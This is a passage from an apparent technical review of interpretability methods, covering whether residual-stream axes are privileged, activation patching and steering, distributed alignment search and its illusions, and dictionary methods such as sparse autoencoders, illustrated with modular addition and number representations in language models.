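The correlations with voxels were very low, at 0.065 and 0.071 in the native axes. Brain recordings are noisy. The researchers selected the most reliable voxels for this comparison, but even these correlated with themselves at only 0.09 and 0.13 between sessions. Rotation reduced the agreement with the brain by 17% and 27%, compared with about 8% for the agreement between models.

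#### The best possible rotation

The native axes are also far from ideal. De Varda and colleagues used gradient descent to find the rotation with the highest matching score, then tested it on held-out data. This rotation beat the native axes for every model and every target. Using all voxels in the language regions, the correlation for the larger set of sentences was 0.037 for a random rotation, 0.044 for the native axes and 0.057 for the best rotation. For the smaller set, the correlations were 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067. In both sets, the native axes are about a third of the way from random to optimal. For the other targets, the best rotation was further ahead of the native axes. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the axes partially canonical.

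One rotation worked about as well for all the linguistic tasks as a separate rotation for each. This isn't very surprising, because the tasks contain only 23 variables and the residual streams have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. If the variables' reading directions are nearly perpendicular, some rotation can place each one close to its own axis. The result shows that these variables are easy to read linearly, but the models mostly don't store them along individual coordinates.

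When de Varda and colleagues fitted linear reading directions for the linguistic variables, the weights did concentrate on fewer coordinates in the native basis than after random rotations, in all 12 models. They suggest that this sparsity could reduce interference between variables, but they did not test this idea.

#### When the preference appears

They compared pairs of Pythia models with different seeds at 29 points during training to find out when the axes become special. Across five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, the difference between native and rotated axes averaged 0.003 before training. This is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the architecture alone contributes little or nothing to the difference. The average reached 0.014 by the end of training, and most of the increase came after the first 60 billion tokens.

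Adam is again a possible cause. It separately scales the update to each weight from an MLP neuron to a residual coordinate, which could lead some coordinates to take most of their input from a few neurons. Such a coordinate would respond to roughly the same things as those neurons, and if similar neurons develop in different models, similar residual coordinates would too. This explanation is untested, and the 12 models weren't trained in matched versions with and without Adam.

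### When networks differ by a rotation

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that separately trained transformers use residual axes that differ by an essentially random rotation. He compared nine copies of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds. He ran the same text through two copies at a time and found the rotation R that brings the activations A₁ of one as close as possible to the activations A₀ of the other. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and its exact solution is R = UVᵀ, where USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of A₁ᵀA₀.

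McCann first measured how far R is from the identity matrix I, which would mean that the axes already agree. The squared distance is

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2·Tr(R)

where Tr(R) is the sum of R's diagonal entries. For a random rotation this sum is close to zero, so with 512 coordinates the distance should be about √1024 = 32. The average over 56 fits was 31.99.

This agreement is less informative than it looks, because the distance would also be 32 if the two networks had identical coordinates in a different order, with none in the same place. R would then be a permutation matrix with zeros on its diagonal. McCann also found that R's eigenvalues are distributed like those of a random rotation. But these eigenvalues can't show whether the native axes are special, because rotating both networks' axes in the same way doesn't change them.

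If individual coordinates matched, R would be close to a permutation. Its distance to the nearest one averaged 29.6, and McCann attributes the small improvement over 32 to the search, which would find a slightly closer permutation for a random matrix too. This rules out broad agreement between individual coordinates, but the test could miss a weak preference. Even if ten of the 512 coordinates matched perfectly, the distance would fall only to about 29.3. A permutation also can't flip signs, so the test misses negative correlations, which de Varda and colleagues counted as matches.

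McCann also tested whether a sparse autoencoder trained on one copy's activations could reconstruct those of another. Without the rotation, it did worse in most layers than always predicting the average activation, but with the rotation it explained 85 to 99% of the variance. But in a smaller network trained on sequences of brackets, noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations scored 94 to 98%, so a high score does not require the two copies to have the same features. The activity of individual dictionary features is a better guide, and its average correlation between two copies of Pythia-70M rose from at most 0.08 without the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 with it. A rotation therefore explains a substantial part, but not all, of the difference between the copies.

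Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, found a similar freedom in transformers with 125 million parameters. Two models trained from different seeds stored concepts in sets of directions about 90 degrees apart, as expected for unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space. Oskin also chose a random basis before training and added a penalty that pushed the middle layers to adopt it. They did, and the models' performance on language tests didn't change.

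#### Where axes have to agree

If a model's residual stream is randomly rotated in a way that preserves the function it computes, almost none of the new coordinates match the original ones. So no theorem could show that two models must have matching residual coordinates just because they compute the same function.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that axes must match under certain conditions in layers with an activation function. Suppose a linear map plus a constant relates two ReLU networks' values before the activation function, both in one layer and in the next. Then each coordinate that the first network uses in the earlier layer matches a coordinate of the second, up to scale, because a ReLU bends its output where its input crosses zero, and a linear map cannot remove the bend or move it to a different input. A coordinate counts as used if its values cross zero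 and the next layer uses the unit's output. If a task needs at least 60 used units and the layer has 100, at least 60% of the axes must match.

The condition that both layers are linearly related is strong. Two copies of the modular-addition network with different key frequencies don't meet it, because no linear map turns a wave of one frequency into a wave of another. The neurons form a privileged basis in each copy, but a neuron for frequency 14 has no counterpart in a copy that doesn't use that frequency. Brown and colleagues also found weak agreement between neurons in image networks. They paired the neurons of separately trained networks as well as possible, and the correlation hardly improved as the networks became wider. For all but the narrowest networks, it was lower after training than before. Giving two networks the same first two blocks and freezing those blocks during training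 raised the agreement considerably.

#### How a weak preference fits with a nearly random rotation

The results of McCann and of de Varda and colleagues are compatible because they concern different questions. A function-preserving rotation shows that a model would work equally well in other axes, but not which of these equivalent models training is likely to produce. Gradient descent from an initialization that favours no direction is equally likely to produce any of them. Adam can make some more likely than others, even though all have the same loss.

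The sizes of the effects fit this explanation. Between models, more than 90% of the correlation that de Varda and colleagues measured remained after a random rotation, so most of the agreement doesn't depend on the native axes. Their comparisons of different seeds covered five model sizes, including Pythia-70M, the model McCann used. In these comparisons, the native axes had an advantage of 0.009 to 0.017 by the end of training. A test for the nearest permutation could easily miss an advantage this small.

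Transferring a direction from one trained copy to another therefore requires aligning the two copies' activations first, since their native coordinates won't match well enough. Anyone who claims that a particular residual coordinate carries a variable should also check that it does so better than the best coordinate after a random rotation. With hundreds of coordinates to choose from, one will often correlate with the variable in any set of axes.

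## Testing whether the network uses the direction

The embedding of the modular-addition network has sizeable vectors for six frequencies, but later parts of the network make significant use of only five. An observer can read the sixth frequency's cosine as easily as the others, so a successful reading doesn't show that the network uses the variable. Testing whether it does requires changing the value that the activation holds and checking whether the output changes.

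### Removing, swapping and steering

Suppose that a variable has the reading direction r and the writing direction u, with r·u = 1. The formula

h′ = h + (t − r·h)·u

sets the variable to any value t. The dot product r·h is its present value, and the formula adds the difference between t and this value along the writing direction. If u is the true writing direction, all other variables keep their values.

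Removal, or ablation, sets t to zero or to the variable's average over many inputs. A swap, which researchers call activation patching or an interchange intervention, sets t to the variable's value on another input. Steering sets t to a value the experimenter chooses.

Removing the direction gives the least specific evidence that the network uses it, because the only expected result is a drop in performance. Performance can also drop because removal creates an unusual activation that disrupts later layers. If performance doesn't change, the network may still use the direction, since other parts of the network may compensate. For example, Rangamani's recurrent network lost almost no accuracy when he deleted any one of its six frequencies.

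A swap lets an experimenter predict a specific answer. If a network is adding 3 and 5, and the experimenter replaces all its information about the 3 with the information it would have about a 10, the network should answer 15. Simply disrupting the computation would rarely produce 15. Steering can test values that no other input supplies, but extreme values may push the activation far outside the range that occurred in training.

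A swap of cos(wx) has to include sin(wx) too. Suppose the angle wx is 90 degrees on one input and 0 degrees on another, so the cosine and sine are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Copying only the cosine from the second input to the first gives (1, 1), which is at 45 degrees, lies outside the circle and matches neither input. In the modular-addition network, one would also have to swap all five key frequencies, because any left unchanged would still push the output towards the old answer.

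### Removal depends on the inner product

In practice, researchers usually have one vector d and subtract the activation's projection onto it:

h′ = h − (d·h)/(d·d)·d

This orthogonal removal uses d for both reading and writing. In the two-unit layer that stores the values 2 and 1 along the writing directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), projecting the activation onto (0.6, 0.8) gives 2.2, so subtracting the projection takes the second variable from 1 to −1.2 instead of 0. If we double unit 2 and adjust the next weights to match, the network computes the same function, but the projection is now 1.41 times the new writing direction, so the same procedure takes the variable to −0.41.

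| Removal | Values afterwards, original axes | Values afterwards, unit 2 doubled |
|---|---|---|
| second variable, orthogonal, along its writing direction | 2 and −1.2 | 2 and −0.41 |
| first variable, orthogonal, along its reading direction | 0 and 2.2 | 0 and 1.41 |
| second variable, matched | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| first variable, matched | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

Orthogonal removal along a probe's weights does set the probe's reading to zero, but it disturbs the other variable. Matched removal, h − (r·h)·u, avoids both errors. Under a change of basis A, the activation becomes Ah, the writing direction becomes Au and the reading stays the same, so

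Ah − (r·h)·Au = A·(h − (r·h)·u)

and the later layers receive the same numbers as before.

In a residual stream with RMSNorm, orthogonal removal has the same effect in equivalent networks, but that effect can still be wrong, as the −1.2 shows. Matched removal requires both directions. Someone with only a probe can estimate the writing direction using the formula of Haufe and colleagues, but the estimate depends on the inputs.

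### The same circles in two algorithms

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that a circular embedding reveals little about how a network uses it. They trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary trained attention, and the other had constant attention, so its attention heads couldn't multiply one variable by another. Both learned circular embeddings whose principal components match sine and cosine waves almost perfectly.

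The network with trained attention appeared to follow the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described, the Clock. The other followed an algorithm that Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza. It averages the two embeddings, which gives the midpoint between two points on a circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2)·(cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The midpoint contains only half the angle of the sum, but the network can double the angle without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The logit for answer c comes out as

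|cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c))

The Clock's logit lacks the factor at the front, which shrinks when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other on the circle. For example, 1 and 7 are opposite on a clock face, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction.

The algorithms therefore lead to different predictions, and Zhong and colleagues tested three of them. They computed how the logits respond to small changes in each input's embedding. This response should be the same for both inputs in the Pizza, but generally not in the Clock. They also measured how much the correct answer's logit depends on the difference a − b, using a score called distance irrelevance. This is the logit's average spread among pairs with the same difference, divided by its spread over all pairs, so a low score means the logit depends heavily on the difference. Finally, they deleted everything from the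 embedding except one or more circles.

| Test | Constant attention | Trained attention |
|---|---|---|
| similarity of the responses to the two inputs | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| accuracy with three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

With only one circle left in its embedding, the constant-attention network was right on 32.8% of pairs, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts. That formula explained 99% of the variance in the remaining logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The embedding also contained three other circles that the network barely used, and keeping only those three gave an accuracy of 16.7%.

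#### A dispute about the Clock

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the two networks use the same algorithm. They downloaded both trained models, grouped the neurons by frequency, and examined their inputs. In both models, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance within a group, and the points formed the disc of midpoints that the Pizza requires. They found the same pattern in hundreds of other networks and conclude that the Clock, though possible in theory, doesn't arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* also describes both models as versions of a single, more abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem.

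These results weaken the claim that the two networks are wholly different, but the measured differences remain. The neurons' inputs can trace the same disc on all actual pairs of numbers even though the networks respond differently to a small change in one embedding, because the changed embedding doesn't correspond to any number. The gap in distance irrelevance is harder to reconcile with a single algorithm, since that score uses only actual inputs. Inspecting the embeddings could not have revealed these differences.

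### The number helix in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, applied swaps and removals to three language models. GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B added numbers from 0 to 99 with accuracies of 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively. They modelled the residual stream at a number *a* as a weighted sum of nine vectors. One vector's weight is *a* itself, and the others' weights are the cosines and sines of *a* with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number, so only eight vectors contribute. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, and they call a line combined with several circles a generalised helix.

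To test the helix, they gave the model a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced the activation at that number with the helix's prediction for the right number. They measured how much the right answer's logit rose. For comparison, they inserted the real activation, its first nine principal components, or a fitted polynomial with nine terms. The table gives the largest rise in any layer of GPT-J.

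| Task | Real activation | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| solving x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, swapping in the helix had 86% of the effect of swapping in the real activation, and did better than the first nine principal components, which capture as much variance as nine dimensions can. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the result doesn't come from the flexibility of the fit. It suggests that the helix contains most of what the model needs for addition. Removing the helix's dimensions from the stream hurt addition roughly as much as removing the whole activation,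 which suggests that the rest of the activation can't replace the helix. For division, multiplication and the equation, the principal components did better than the helix, so the models probably store something else about numbers too.

The helix for the answer a + b appears at the last token. In GPT-J, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 mostly build it, and those in layers 19 to 27 mostly turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this as compelling evidence for the Clock, but the Pizza also ends with the cosine and sine of the sum, so finding the answer's helix doesn't show which one the model uses. They acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two inputs. Their interventions support the claim that the models use these variables, but don't establish which algorithm computes the sum.

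### Searching for a direction by its effect

The interventions so far start from known directions. Distributed alignment search, introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023), instead searches for directions along which swapping values has the right effect. The researcher first writes down an algorithm with named intermediate variables, then tests whether some part of the activation plays the role of each variable.

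Their smallest example is a network that computes whether two statements p and q are both true. It receives 1 for true and 0 for false, rotates the pair (p, q) by 20 degrees, adds the two resulting units and subtracts 1.8. A positive result means "true". Suppose p is false and q is true, and we swap in the value of p from an input where both are true. The output should become "true". The units are −0.34 and 0.94 on the first input and 0.60 and 1.28 on the second. Copying unit 1 from the second input to the first gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is "false". If we rotate the activations back by 20 degrees before the swap, the coordinates are p and q themselves, and the swap gives "true".

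In a larger network, the search proceeds as follows.

1. Freeze the network and choose a layer and the number of dimensions to swap.
2. Start from some rotation of the layer's axes, and rotate the activations of two inputs with it.
3. Copy the chosen coordinates from one activation to the other, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Compare its output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the error.

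The success rate on such swaps is called interchange intervention accuracy. A score of 1 for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the algorithm (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025). *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) adds a mask to the search, so that the search also learns how many dimensions to swap.

Geiger and colleagues trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, equal or unequal. With 16 neurons in the first layer, the search found two subspaces that behaved as the variables "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal", with an accuracy of 100%. Assigning the variables to groups of neurons instead gave at most 60% in a brute-force search, and 73% with the assignment closest to the learned rotation. Accuracy for a rival algorithm, in which the network stores the identity of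 the first object, stayed near the chance level of 50%, which shows that the method can reject a hypothesis.

Restricting the search to rotations limits what it can find, because a rotation reads and writes each variable along the same vector. In the two-unit layer, changing only the first variable requires writing along (1, 0), but reading only that variable requires reading along (1, −0.75). A general invertible matrix can give this variable its own axis, but a rotation cannot. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general search that allows any learnable invertible function and has a separate subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

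### How Llama counts months and weekdays

Feucht and colleagues used this search to show that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. Up to the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting month at the last token with over 95% accuracy. Just after that MLP, the accuracy fell by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the answer began to work. The model therefore combines the two inputs in that MLP.

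If the model computed its answer by moving around the circle of months, the circle should be present at the last token, where that computation happens. The circle appears at the word for the month in many successive layers, but at the last token, probes could not reliably find one until layers 22 to 25. The probes searched only the five largest principal components, so they could have missed a weaker circle.

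Swaps between tasks give better evidence. Feucht and colleagues took the activation from "6+8=" and inserted the relevant part into a question about months. The model then tended to answer "February", the month that corresponds to 14. Such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. In the other direction, a swap from "six months after August" into an addition problem should make the model answer 14. The model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never named a month. It also gave different answers for sums of 3 and 15, which both correspond to March. A circle of months puts these two sums at the same point, so the swapped activation must have contained more than a position on that circle.

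#### Steering with probes from another task

They then trained linear probes on addition problems to read the cosine and sine of the sum at many periods. The readings were reliable for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They used the probes' directions to change the sum in questions about months, weekdays and hours, which the probes had never been trained on. For instance, changing the sum in "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. In all the tasks, the probability moved towards the intended answers.

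To get this effect, Feucht and colleagues had to set the circles' radius to ten times its observed size. They suggest that these features alone may not fully override later computation. The steering formula may be another reason. It adds multiples of the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, so it writes along a reading direction. Adding one unit of this vector changes the reading by the length of the original weight vector. If that length were 0.1, steering would need a factor of ten just to move the reading by the intended amount, and it would also change other variables. Steering along the matching writing directions would show how much of the factor of ten is still needed.

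The search also led to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the MLP, that write strongly to the subspace that holds the sum. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%. Each of the 28 has one of the six periods. Two of them track whether the sum is odd or even, and removing only these two moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours with the wrong parity. This is much stronger evidence than a general drop in accuracy, because it is the error one would expect from losing that variable.

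A network's errors can also be some evidence that it encodes a variable, even without an intervention. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) found that when the language model Qwen3.5-2B gets the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit has the right parity 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% by chance. The Llama and Gemma models tested showed no such pattern. The paper studied only the models' answers, so its result can't show where Qwen stores parity or whether parity has a direction in activation space.

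### An interpretability illusion

A search for directions with the right effect may find one that, when changed, creates an effect the network doesn't normally have. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 2·unit 2 + unit 3. Unit 1 varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero, and unit 3 carries x to the output.

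Swapping between the inputs 1 and 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0), which doesn't involve unit 3, changes the activation (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, so the swap succeeds completely. It works by reading the difference between the inputs from unit 1 and writing it to unit 2, which normally contributes nothing to the output.

To see whether this happens in practice, Makelov and colleagues studied sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go shopping, John gives some milk to someone, and GPT-2 small has to complete the sentence with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send information about the position of the repeated name to heads in later layers, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless ran distributed alignment search on this MLP's neurons.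 They measured how much swapping the name positions reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

| What they swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| the whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| the direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| the same direction without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |

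In the MLP, swapping one direction had a much larger effect than swapping the entire activation, and most of this effect vanished when the swap left out the part of the direction that the output weights ignore. The output weights ignore at least 2,304 of the layer's 3,072 dimensions, so the search has many such directions to draw on, and it found an effective one even after the MLP's weights had been replaced with random numbers. All three swaps worked in the residual stream, where the part left out was the one ignored by the three attention heads that mainly read the name position. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the stream's direction is genuine and the MLP's is an illusion.

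#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test also rejects good directions. In the copying network, everyone would accept unit 3, with the direction (0, 0, 1). Part of this direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output. Swapping along the full direction changes the output from 1 to 5, but swapping along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), changes it from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the effect. Wu and colleagues argue that activations will usually vary in directions that have no effect on the next layer, and that effects like the one in the MLP are facts about the network, not illusions. They also point out that swaps along the MLP's direction changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything.

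Their counterexample depends on how the remainder is scaled. Makelov and colleagues scale it to length 1 before testing it. Wu and colleagues expect this to make the loss larger, but in the copying network it restores the full effect for both the accepted direction and the illusory one. This happens because the output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1), and both remainders point along it. Without scaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the accepted one. The test therefore cannot be used to distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without scaling.

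The difficulty arises because one vector is used for both reading and writing. Every real activation of the copying network is a multiple of (1, 0, 1). Replacing 1 with 5 along unit 3 gives (1, 0, 5), and the illusory swap gives (3, 2, 1). No input produces either activation. A matched swap reads with (0, 2, 1) and writes along (1, 0, 1), which gives (5, 0, 5), the network's own activation for the input 5. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer would put the illusory direction in the role of unit 3. Because the layer is linear, the function it computes gives no reason to prefer the native coordinates.

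In GPT-2, such a change would have to mix activations from different components, and the comparison with the whole MLP doesn't depend on the disputed test. Replacing all of the MLP's activation with its activation on the other sentence barely affects the answer, so this MLP doesn't pass on the name position in normal operation. Wu and colleagues are right that the direction has a real effect, and it is useful to know what an experimenter can make the network do. But a claim that the network uses a variable is about what it does when no one alters its activations. Swapping the whole component is an easy way to check this.

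### Can any network match any algorithm?

Geiger and colleagues noted that their search would also be well defined with nonlinear maps in place of rotations, as long as these are invertible and differentiable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves, under fairly mild assumptions, that any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if the maps are unrestricted. A perfect match with such maps is therefore no evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

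The result relies on an idea similar to the earlier argument that every function of the input has a reading direction when there are few inputs. If different inputs have different activations, an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table, assigning to each activation whatever values the algorithm's variables should have. After a swap, the map must turn the new combination of values back into an activation from which the network gives the predicted answer. It can do this for every combination, provided that the layer can produce every answer, and the map is then performing the computation attributed to the network.

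Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice, using language models with random weights, which can't complete the sentences about Mary and John. They found nonlinear maps with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% in these models. Geiger and colleagues had already found a milder version of the problem with rotations. When they ran their search on untrained networks, the accuracy stayed at chance in small ones but rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

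No one has refuted the theorem, and the replies to it concern what else a claim must satisfy. Sutter and colleagues themselves conclude that researchers need an assumption about how networks encode information. Linearity is one such assumption, but they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in a map to get a better match.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the question to generalisation and prediction. A map that captures a real variable should work on inputs it was not fitted to, whereas a map that works like a lookup list gives no predictions for them. The probes of Feucht and colleagues pass a demanding version of this test, because they were fitted to addition and steered answers about weekdays. Two other simple checks are to run the same search on an untrained network of the same size, and to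 confirm that the network being studied performs the task without any intervention. The random language models fail the second check.

The reading directions in the modular-addition network are less vulnerable to this problem, because Nanda and colleagues took them from the output weights instead of searching for directions with a desired effect.

### Harding's criteria for representation

Philosophers have long asked what makes an internal state a representation of something. Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns their discussion into three criteria for when a component of a language model represents a property. The component must carry information about the property, the rest of the model must use that information for its task, and the component must be able to misrepresent the property.

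Probes with suitable controls test whether a component carries information about a property, and removing the component tests whether the network uses it. But removal alone can't show that the network uses the component as information about that property rather than about something correlated with it. Swaps and steering give better evidence because they also create cases of misrepresentation. If an intervention sets the component to its value for 14 when the question was about a different sum, and the model answers "February", the model has acted on a false value, as one would expect if the component stood for the sum.

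The illusory direction in GPT-2's MLP shows why the same component of the activation must meet all the criteria. The output weights remove the part of the direction that carries the information, and the part that does affect the output carries almost none under normal conditions. Swapping activations along the combined direction appears to meet all three criteria, though neither part meets them all. Matched reading and writing directions reduce this risk, as long as the writing direction comes from how the activation changes with the variable and not from a search for the largest effect.

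Whether a component misrepresents a variable also matters for explaining mistakes. Llama often gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong. When Feucht and colleagues moved activations from these wrongly answered questions into addition problems, the model gave the correct sum in 63% of cases. In those cases, the component held the right sum, and the error arose later, when the model converted the sum into a month.

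## Choosing a basis when no variable is named in advance

The Fourier transform can find the writing direction of cos(wx) only because someone has already named cos(wx) as a candidate. No one has a complete list of the variables in a language model, so researchers would like to work out the variables and their directions together, from the activations. But the activations alone can't settle the matter. In the two-unit layer from the first section, every activation equals cos(wx)·(2, 1) + sin(wx)·(1, 1), but it also equals

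[cos(wx) + sin(wx)]·(1, 1) + cos(wx)·(1, 0)

For example, both formulas give (2, 1) when x = 0. Nothing in the activations makes the cosine and the sine a better pair of variables than the cosine and the sum of the two.

In general, let the columns of a matrix D be the writing directions and let z be the list of the variables' values, so that the activation is h = Dz. Researchers call D a dictionary. For any invertible matrix B,

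Dz = (DB)·(B⁻¹z)

so DB is another dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly, with the variables B⁻¹z. With ten variables, B has 100 free entries. Yao and colleagues separate this ambiguity from a function-preserving change of basis, which alters the activations and the weights. Here the network stays exactly as it is, and only our description of it changes. To pick one description we have to assume something about the variables.

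### Variance

Principal component analysis assumes that the writing directions are perpendicular and the variables uncorrelated. If all the variances differ, these two conditions determine every direction up to its sign. The two-unit layer doesn't meet the first condition, because (2, 1) and (1, 1) are not perpendicular. Its leading principal component accounts for 98% of the variance and equals 2.23·cos(wx) + 1.38·sin(wx), a mixture of the two variables.

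Even when the assumptions hold, if the activations vary equally in every direction of a plane, any two perpendicular axes in that plane qualify as principal components. Nearly equal variances are almost as much of a problem. Suppose two uncorrelated variables have variances of 1 and 1.1, and their writing directions have length 1 and are 84 degrees apart. The leading component then lies 54 degrees from the lower-variance variable's direction and 30 degrees from the higher-variance one's, so it mixes both heavily.

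The modular-addition network is prone to this problem because it uses several frequencies about equally. In 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a replication with p = 113, the trained network used four frequencies (21, 44, 34 and 26), each accounting for 17 to 27% of the embedding's variance. The eight largest singular values, which are proportional to the standard deviations along the principal components, ranged only from 4.63 to 6.19, and the top two components held only 30% of the variance. Earlier researchers had plotted such embeddings along the top two components to show a circle. In this replication the same plot is a shapeless blob, whether the network is untrained, has memorised its training pairs or has learned to add without error.

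The embeddings still formed a clean circle when 575-lab projected them onto the plane of a single frequency, and 97.6 to 99.6% of the signal in each plane oscillated at that frequency. The baseline is about 50%, because choosing a plane to fit a frequency guarantees a partial match. But finding each plane requires knowing its frequency. Without the frequencies, principal components can reveal the eight-dimensional subspace that the four circles span, but not how to divide it into planes.

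A tie between the cosine and sine of one frequency matters less, because every axis in their plane still corresponds to a wave of that frequency at some phase. The principal components of the two networks that Zhong and colleagues compared matched single waves, so principal component analysis can succeed on this task when the frequencies differ enough in strength.

### Independence and sparsity

Consider two variables s₁ and s₂ that are zero on most inputs. Of 100 equally likely inputs, both are zero on 64. One of them is 1 or −1 and the other zero on 32, with eight inputs for each of the four possibilities. On the last four inputs both are nonzero, with each combination of signs occurring once. These two variables are independent. A rotation by 45 degrees turns them into the mixtures

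m₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and m₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

The mixtures have the same variances as the originals and are also uncorrelated, so no method that uses only the covariance matrix can distinguish the two pairs. The sum of absolute values does differ between them. Replacing the originals with the mixtures raises it from 1 to 1.41 for the input (1, 0) and lowers it from 2 to 1.41 for (1, 1). Inputs with one active variable are eight times as common as inputs with two, so the average over all inputs rises from 0.40 to 0.51.

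| | two sparse variables | their mixtures | cosines of two frequencies | their mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| variance of each | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| covariance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| average sum of absolute values | 0.40 | 0.51 | 1.27 | 1.15 |
| kurtosis of each | 5 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

Independent component analysis uses the last row to search for variables that are as independent as possible. Mixing independent variables generally brings their distribution closer to a normal one, which has a kurtosis of 3, so the search looks for the directions along which the data are least normal. Here it chooses the original sparse variables, which have a kurtosis of 5, over their mixtures, which have a kurtosis of 4. The method fails if the variables are normal with equal variance, because every rotation then gives the same distribution. It therefore requires that at most one variable be normally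 distributed.

Sparse methods minimise the sum of absolute values or a similar penalty. According to Yao and colleagues, such a penalty determines B except for the order and signs of the variables.

The right-hand half of the table shows a case where the assumption is wrong. A cosine is nonzero on almost every input, and for cosines of two unrelated frequencies, the mixtures have a lower sum of absolute values than the cosines themselves. Minimising that sum would therefore mix the frequencies of the modular-addition network. Choosing the directions whose kurtosis is furthest from 3 would separate the frequencies, since a single cosine has a kurtosis of 1.5 and a mixture has 2.25. It would not determine the phase, because cos(wx + φ) has a kurtosis of 1.5 for every φ.

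Looking for independent variables can also recover the wrong ones. Suppose that on every input one of s₁ and s₂ is 1 or −1 and the other is zero, with all four cases equally common. Then m₁ and m₂ are each 0.71 or −0.71, and all four combinations are equally common, so the mixtures are independent even though the original variables are not. Independent component analysis would return the mixtures, while a sparse method would return the original variables.

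### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a sparse dictionary from activations. Its encoder computes z = σ(Wh + b), where σ is a function such as ReLU that sets many entries to zero, and its decoder returns Dz plus a constant. The rows of W are reading directions and the columns of D are writing directions. Training minimises the squared difference between h and its reconstruction, plus a multiple of the sum of the entries of z. Designers usually keep the columns of D at length 1, because shrinking z and stretching D would otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Since z can't be negative, the directions can't be flipped in sign, and only their order is arbitrary. A newer version, TopK, replaces the penalty by keeping only the k largest entries of z.

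An SAE's dictionary usually has many more columns than the layer has units, so it can represent features in superposition, unlike principal components, which never outnumber the units.

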